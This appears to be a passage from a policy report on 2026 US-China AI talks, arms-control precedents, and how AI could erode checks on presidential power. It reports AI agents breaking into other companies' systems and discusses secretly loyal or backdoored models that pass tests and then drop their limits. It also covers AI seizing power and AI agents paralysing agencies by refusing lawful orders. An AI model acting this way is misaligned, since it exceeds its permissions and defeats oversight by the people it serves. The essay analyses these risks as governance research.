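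Official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 achieved little. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. He thought 2026 was a better time to try again because China had begun to take these risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab had tested models for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

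Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Their officials also held a new round of AI talks in September, which China's commerce ministry said were the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade consultations gives the talks a regular schedule, but it also means a tariff dispute could disrupt them, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027.

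On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements, which commit both sides to exchange views on risks and benefits, starting with a meeting in November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement still uses the term AI.

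Neither announcement specifies which incidents a government has to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It isn't clear, for instance, that such a channel would have required Washington to tell Beijing when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Officials will be tempted to read a vague rule narrowly to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident to a rival.

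Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller agenda on November 10, when he said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer had similarly suggested in May that they compare how each country organises red-team tests but withhold details that could help someone steal data or build a biological weapon. Sharing methods wouldn't oblige either government to test a model or delay its release, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

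Nine days after Bessent's speech, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached their understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, though its scope is still unclear. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Checking compliance would be much harder than measuring a data centre, because an inspector watching a drone couldn't tell whether a person had approved its target, and a software update could remove the human approval step overnight.

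AsiaOne reported that Bessent didn't expect competition over AI to affect the military understanding. Trump indicated that the understanding relied on both leaders staying in office. He told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but the Constitution requires Trump to leave office in January 2029.

### What the wider declarations require

The World AI Cooperation Organization has the firmest legal basis of the new international efforts, since China has ratified its founding agreement. But joining the organisation doesn't necessarily mean accepting limits on AI. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer described the organisation as China's bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that it was gaining support, and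 noted that China's earlier organisations of this kind hadn't been very successful.

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States or China, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory could comply without changing much.

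Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal is not binding. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council, and a new treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Trump had just told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Guterres's term ends on December 31, so a successor would have to persuade Trump.

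### Do leaders sign only what they already intend?

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that governments usually comply with treaties, but argued that this was often because the treaties required little more than the governments would have done anyway. High compliance would then show only that leaders choose easy promises. The 2024 nuclear statement fits this argument well, at least on the American side. A promise to give up AI hacking tools would be a harder test, and Werbach thinks neither country is likely to give up that ability.

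The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports the sceptics even more strongly. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little change in American policy. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The convention had no inspections that might have caught this.

The INF Treaty is harder to explain for people who doubt that treaties change what states do. NATO had spent years preparing its new missiles and started deploying them in 1983, despite large protests in Europe. Under the treaty, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. It is unlikely that either would have destroyed so many if the other had not. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu also found statistical evidence that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue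 nuclear weapons, even after trying to account for the fact that countries with little interest in such weapons are more likely to join.

Even an agreement without legal force can last for a while. In 1979, Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, but the Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, yet he largely kept to its limits until 1986 because he expected the Soviet Union to do the same. A political commitment on AI could also survive a change of president if each government could see that the other was keeping it.

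Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Both teams could measure the vehicles that left and look inside some of them. Trump and Xi have not announced anything similar for frontier AI, but an equivalent agreement might put Chinese officials outside a data centre in Texas and American officials outside one in Inner Mongolia.

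## How advanced AI could weaken existing constraints

Most constraints on Trump and Xi depend on people, such as export officials who object to a licence or judges who suspend an order. Advanced AI could take over officials' jobs, hide the reasons for decisions from judges and legislators, and leave everyone less time to object.

### Replacing people who can refuse

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got in anyway and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out, and that he hadn't done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

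Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a leader with advanced enough AI might not need anyone like that commander. They reason that a leader who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, needs many people to go along, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to process them, but that AI systems will become able to do most of this work, including the fighting. Governments will then have good reasons to let AI do it, because they could lose to a rival that automates its army.

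The last premise is that whoever controls the systems can make them loyal. A president could have the military buy systems that obey the president above everyone else. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and it might pass every security test before the military installed it. Or a few people could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. If all the premises are true, a small group, or even one person, could take power in an established democracy.

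The premise that leaders need people to carry out their orders has the best support. The more people an order requires, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose an illegal order requires 20 people, each of whom independently complies with probability 0.9. All 20 will comply about 12% of the time. If AI systems that always obey take over 15 of the jobs, the remaining five people will all comply about 59% of the time.

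Replacing officials with AI could weaken the constraints on a president even if they aren't planning a coup. Reporters learned from people with knowledge of the matter that the Commerce Department had rushed H200 licences. If an AI system had reviewed the applications, there might have been nobody to object or call a journalist. In China, AI could remove the main practical limit on Xi, which is that local officials often only pretend to carry out his instructions. AI agents that inspected companies and reported directly to Beijing would have no careers to protect. They would help Xi enforce any instruction, including a safety rule.

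Sceptics can point out that a plotter would have to trust the AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to seize power instead, because people could no longer control them. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems without their developers intending it, which should make a careful leader hesitate. A reckless leader might still try, and the result could be worse than an ordinary coup.

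Several American companies train frontier models, so a president's opponents would also have AI, and exclusive control of it is unlikely for now. But having AI would help the opponents much less if the president's systems ran the army's drones and soldiers could occupy the data centres the opponents relied on. This protection would also weaken if the government merged the companies' projects into one, or if one company kept a far stronger model to itself.

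The need for physical force is the best reason to think that such a coup is not imminent. A model in a data centre can't occupy a parliament building, and armies still consist mostly of people. But a plotter wouldn't have to replace every soldier. A few automated units might be enough if the other soldiers stayed in their barracks, as soldiers often do when they aren't sure who is winning. Armies will also choose their autonomous weapons years before those weapons could replace most soldiers, so any rule about who can command the weapons has to come early.

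### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for secret government programmes that rely on AI. Outsiders can't see into the programme, and the people inside it may not understand why the AI system gave a particular answer. Faiza Patel reviews Deeks's book on the problem in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025).

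If an AI-guided drone hits the wrong building, a congressional committee may not learn how much of the decision the system made or what caused the error. The committee may not even know to ask whether analysts relied on AI for the intelligence behind the strike. Government lawyers may also be unable to trace which data went into a model, especially if a contractor trained it. In older secret programmes, legislators could at least ask the responsible official to explain a decision behind closed doors, but with AI the official might be unable to explain it because nobody knows how it was made.

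Deeks wants Congress to pass a law that restricts high-risk uses of AI in national security and makes agencies report on them, as they already do for covert operations. The president would also have to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, much as presidents must when they send troops into combat. A joint congressional committee would specialise in the subject.

Patel doubts that these models fit AI well. A covert operation or a troop deployment is a single event, while a system that helps commanders choose targets may run all day and produce thousands of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which of them it wanted to hear about, and its members might not have the expertise to judge them. They might not want to look closely either, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

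Congress could reduce some of the secrecy around the government's AI systems by requiring the government to consider declassifying information about them. It once did this for important rulings of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and the public learned a good deal from the redacted versions. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year but didn't provide for publishing the lists.

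Patel also thought AI companies were unlikely to restrain security agencies, because the companies were urging those agencies to use more AI. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms seven months later was a partial exception. Without the public dispute over those terms, outsiders would know much less about what the Pentagon wanted from Claude.

### Decisions too fast to check

A US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. Some analysts think this would leave the president less than 10 minutes to decide. Officers have to follow an order only if it is legal, but the research service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead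 to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

Speed is now the usual justification for this power, but it can't have been the original one. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the first written policy to 1948. The Soviet Union didn't test an atomic bomb until 1949, and neither country had missiles that could cross an ocean until the late 1950s.

The president's nuclear authority is much broader than its justification. It covers a first strike against a country that hasn't attacked, even though a president could discuss such a strike with congressional leaders for days beforehand. Bills to restrict first use have been before Congress for years without passing. Such a law might also face a constitutional challenge. The Congressional Research Service treats sole authority as part of the president's role as commander in chief, while the Federation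 of American Scientists thinks it rests largely on policy tradition.

AI decisions allow very different amounts of time. Apart from the nuclear figure, the times below are rough guesses.

| Decision | Time it allows | Check that could work in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Firing back at incoming nuclear missiles | Under 10 minutes | A call with military advisers |
| Cutting off an AI agent that is breaking into other systems | Minutes to hours | An engineer or duty officer |
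| Halting a training run | Days to weeks | A judge or congressional leaders |
| Buying autonomous weapons | Months to years | A vote in Congress on funding |

Only the first two kinds of decision must be made too fast for a court or legislature to act, since even Anthropic's quick injunction took 27 days. A president who gets emergency power over AI for the second kind of decision could easily end up using it for the other two. Congress could prevent this by letting an official halt a training run immediately but making the order lapse after, say, two weeks unless a judge extended it.

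AI could also shorten the time available for decisions and oversight. If an AI-run cyberattack spread through a power grid in seconds, a president couldn't approve each countermeasure and would have to let another AI system respond on its own. The president, like everyone else, would then lose control of the decision. Deeks worries that autonomous cyber operations could start an armed conflict this way before Congress knew about them. But AI could also speed up some checks by helping judges' clerks or committee staff review thousands of documents in an afternoon.

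### The law on human control of nuclear weapons

In section 1638 of the defence law for 2025, Congress declared a US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section sets no penalty and doesn't name anyone to enforce the policy. Its wording is weaker than the claim in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making.

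Section 1638 also doesn't limit the president, who alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It is meant to keep people involved in carrying out that decision, much like the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024. Congress also welcomed AI in early-warning networks, so a president might have to decide within 10 minutes whether to believe an alarm from an AI system.

Senator Mark Kelly tried to extend the idea to other weapons by adding a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The effect of such a rule depends on how its terms are defined. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Patel notes that it does not define "appropriate" or specify who decides.

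### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in powerful government jobs should refuse to break the law, as a conscientious official would. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits their boss.

They argue that punishment after the fact wouldn't be enough, because an AI agent doesn't fear prison and the law often protects the government from lawsuits. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny an inmate medicine, and the inmate's eyesight is permanently damaged. The inmate could sue a human warden but not an AI agent that did the same thing, because the agent isn't a legal person. In some states, the inmate couldn't sue the state either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that punishment might not deter AI agents at all, since their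 motivations may differ greatly from ours.

The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without legal rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that lack legal personality.

AI agents that follow the law could make a government harder to abuse than it is now. In the earlier example, 15 obedient AI systems raised an illegal order's chance of success from 12% to 59%. If the 15 were copies of one model that refused such an order 95% of the time, and all made the same choice, the order's chance of success would fall to about 3%. But if all 15 wrongly refused a lawful order, they could paralyse an agency.

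If a president objected to requiring government AI agents to obey the law, Congress would have to enforce the requirement. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that Congress fund these agents only if they pass a test of obedience to the law. Either house could refuse the money, so a president couldn't remove the condition with a veto. Courts could also cancel official directives that came from agents without such safeguards. But the executive branch would probably run the tests, and a president could dismiss an official who failed a favoured system. A model might also behave well under test and badly afterwards, or drop its limits when given a secret phrase.

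It is also unclear whose interpretation of the law an AI agent should follow. Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If AI agents had to accept these, a president could get around an agent's refusal by having a lawyer write a memo saying the action is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents instead predict how a court would rule, but many questions about presidential power never reach a court. A single judge's ruling might also change the behaviour of every government agent at once, so they suggest giving such cases to panels of randomly chosen judges.

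### Shared control, audits and whistleblowers

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their strongest systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to corrupt more than one system. The allied partnership that Belfield describes would go further, because no single government or company would own the models. He thinks this would make misuse less likely than in a project run by one state.

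Allies could enforce shared control of an encrypted model by splitting its key, so that the model worked only if, for example, three of five governments agreed. They could also stop supplying chipmaking equipment to a partner that broke the rules. But if the data centres were in the United States, a president could send troops to seize them. Once someone had copied the unlocked weights, the model could be run without the key. Spreading the data centres across several countries would reduce the danger of such a seizure but give thieves more places to attack.

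Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits to check AI systems for secret loyalties. A president has good reason to support these audits, since a weapon that secretly obeyed a company's chief executive would threaten the president first, but might object if auditors asked whether the weapon would help the White House break the law. Illinois will require outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but it can't send auditors into a classified Pentagon programme. Congress could send auditors from the Government Accountability Office, but the Pentagon would have to let them in.

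Whistleblower laws are easier to enforce against companies than against presidents. If an AI company punished an employee for giving a warning, the employee could sue under California's SB 53. Someone in a classified federal programme would normally go to an inspector general, an internal watchdog whom the president can remove. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge found this unlawful but didn't reinstate them. A right to go straight to a congressional committee would be safer, since a president can't dismiss its members.

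Automation would also leave fewer people who could report wrongdoing. If 20 people know about an illegal programme and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. With three people, it is about 14%. Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for the offices that oversee AI in security agencies. A president who objected could leave the posts empty, and Congress would then have to withhold funding for something the president wanted more than to keep them empty.
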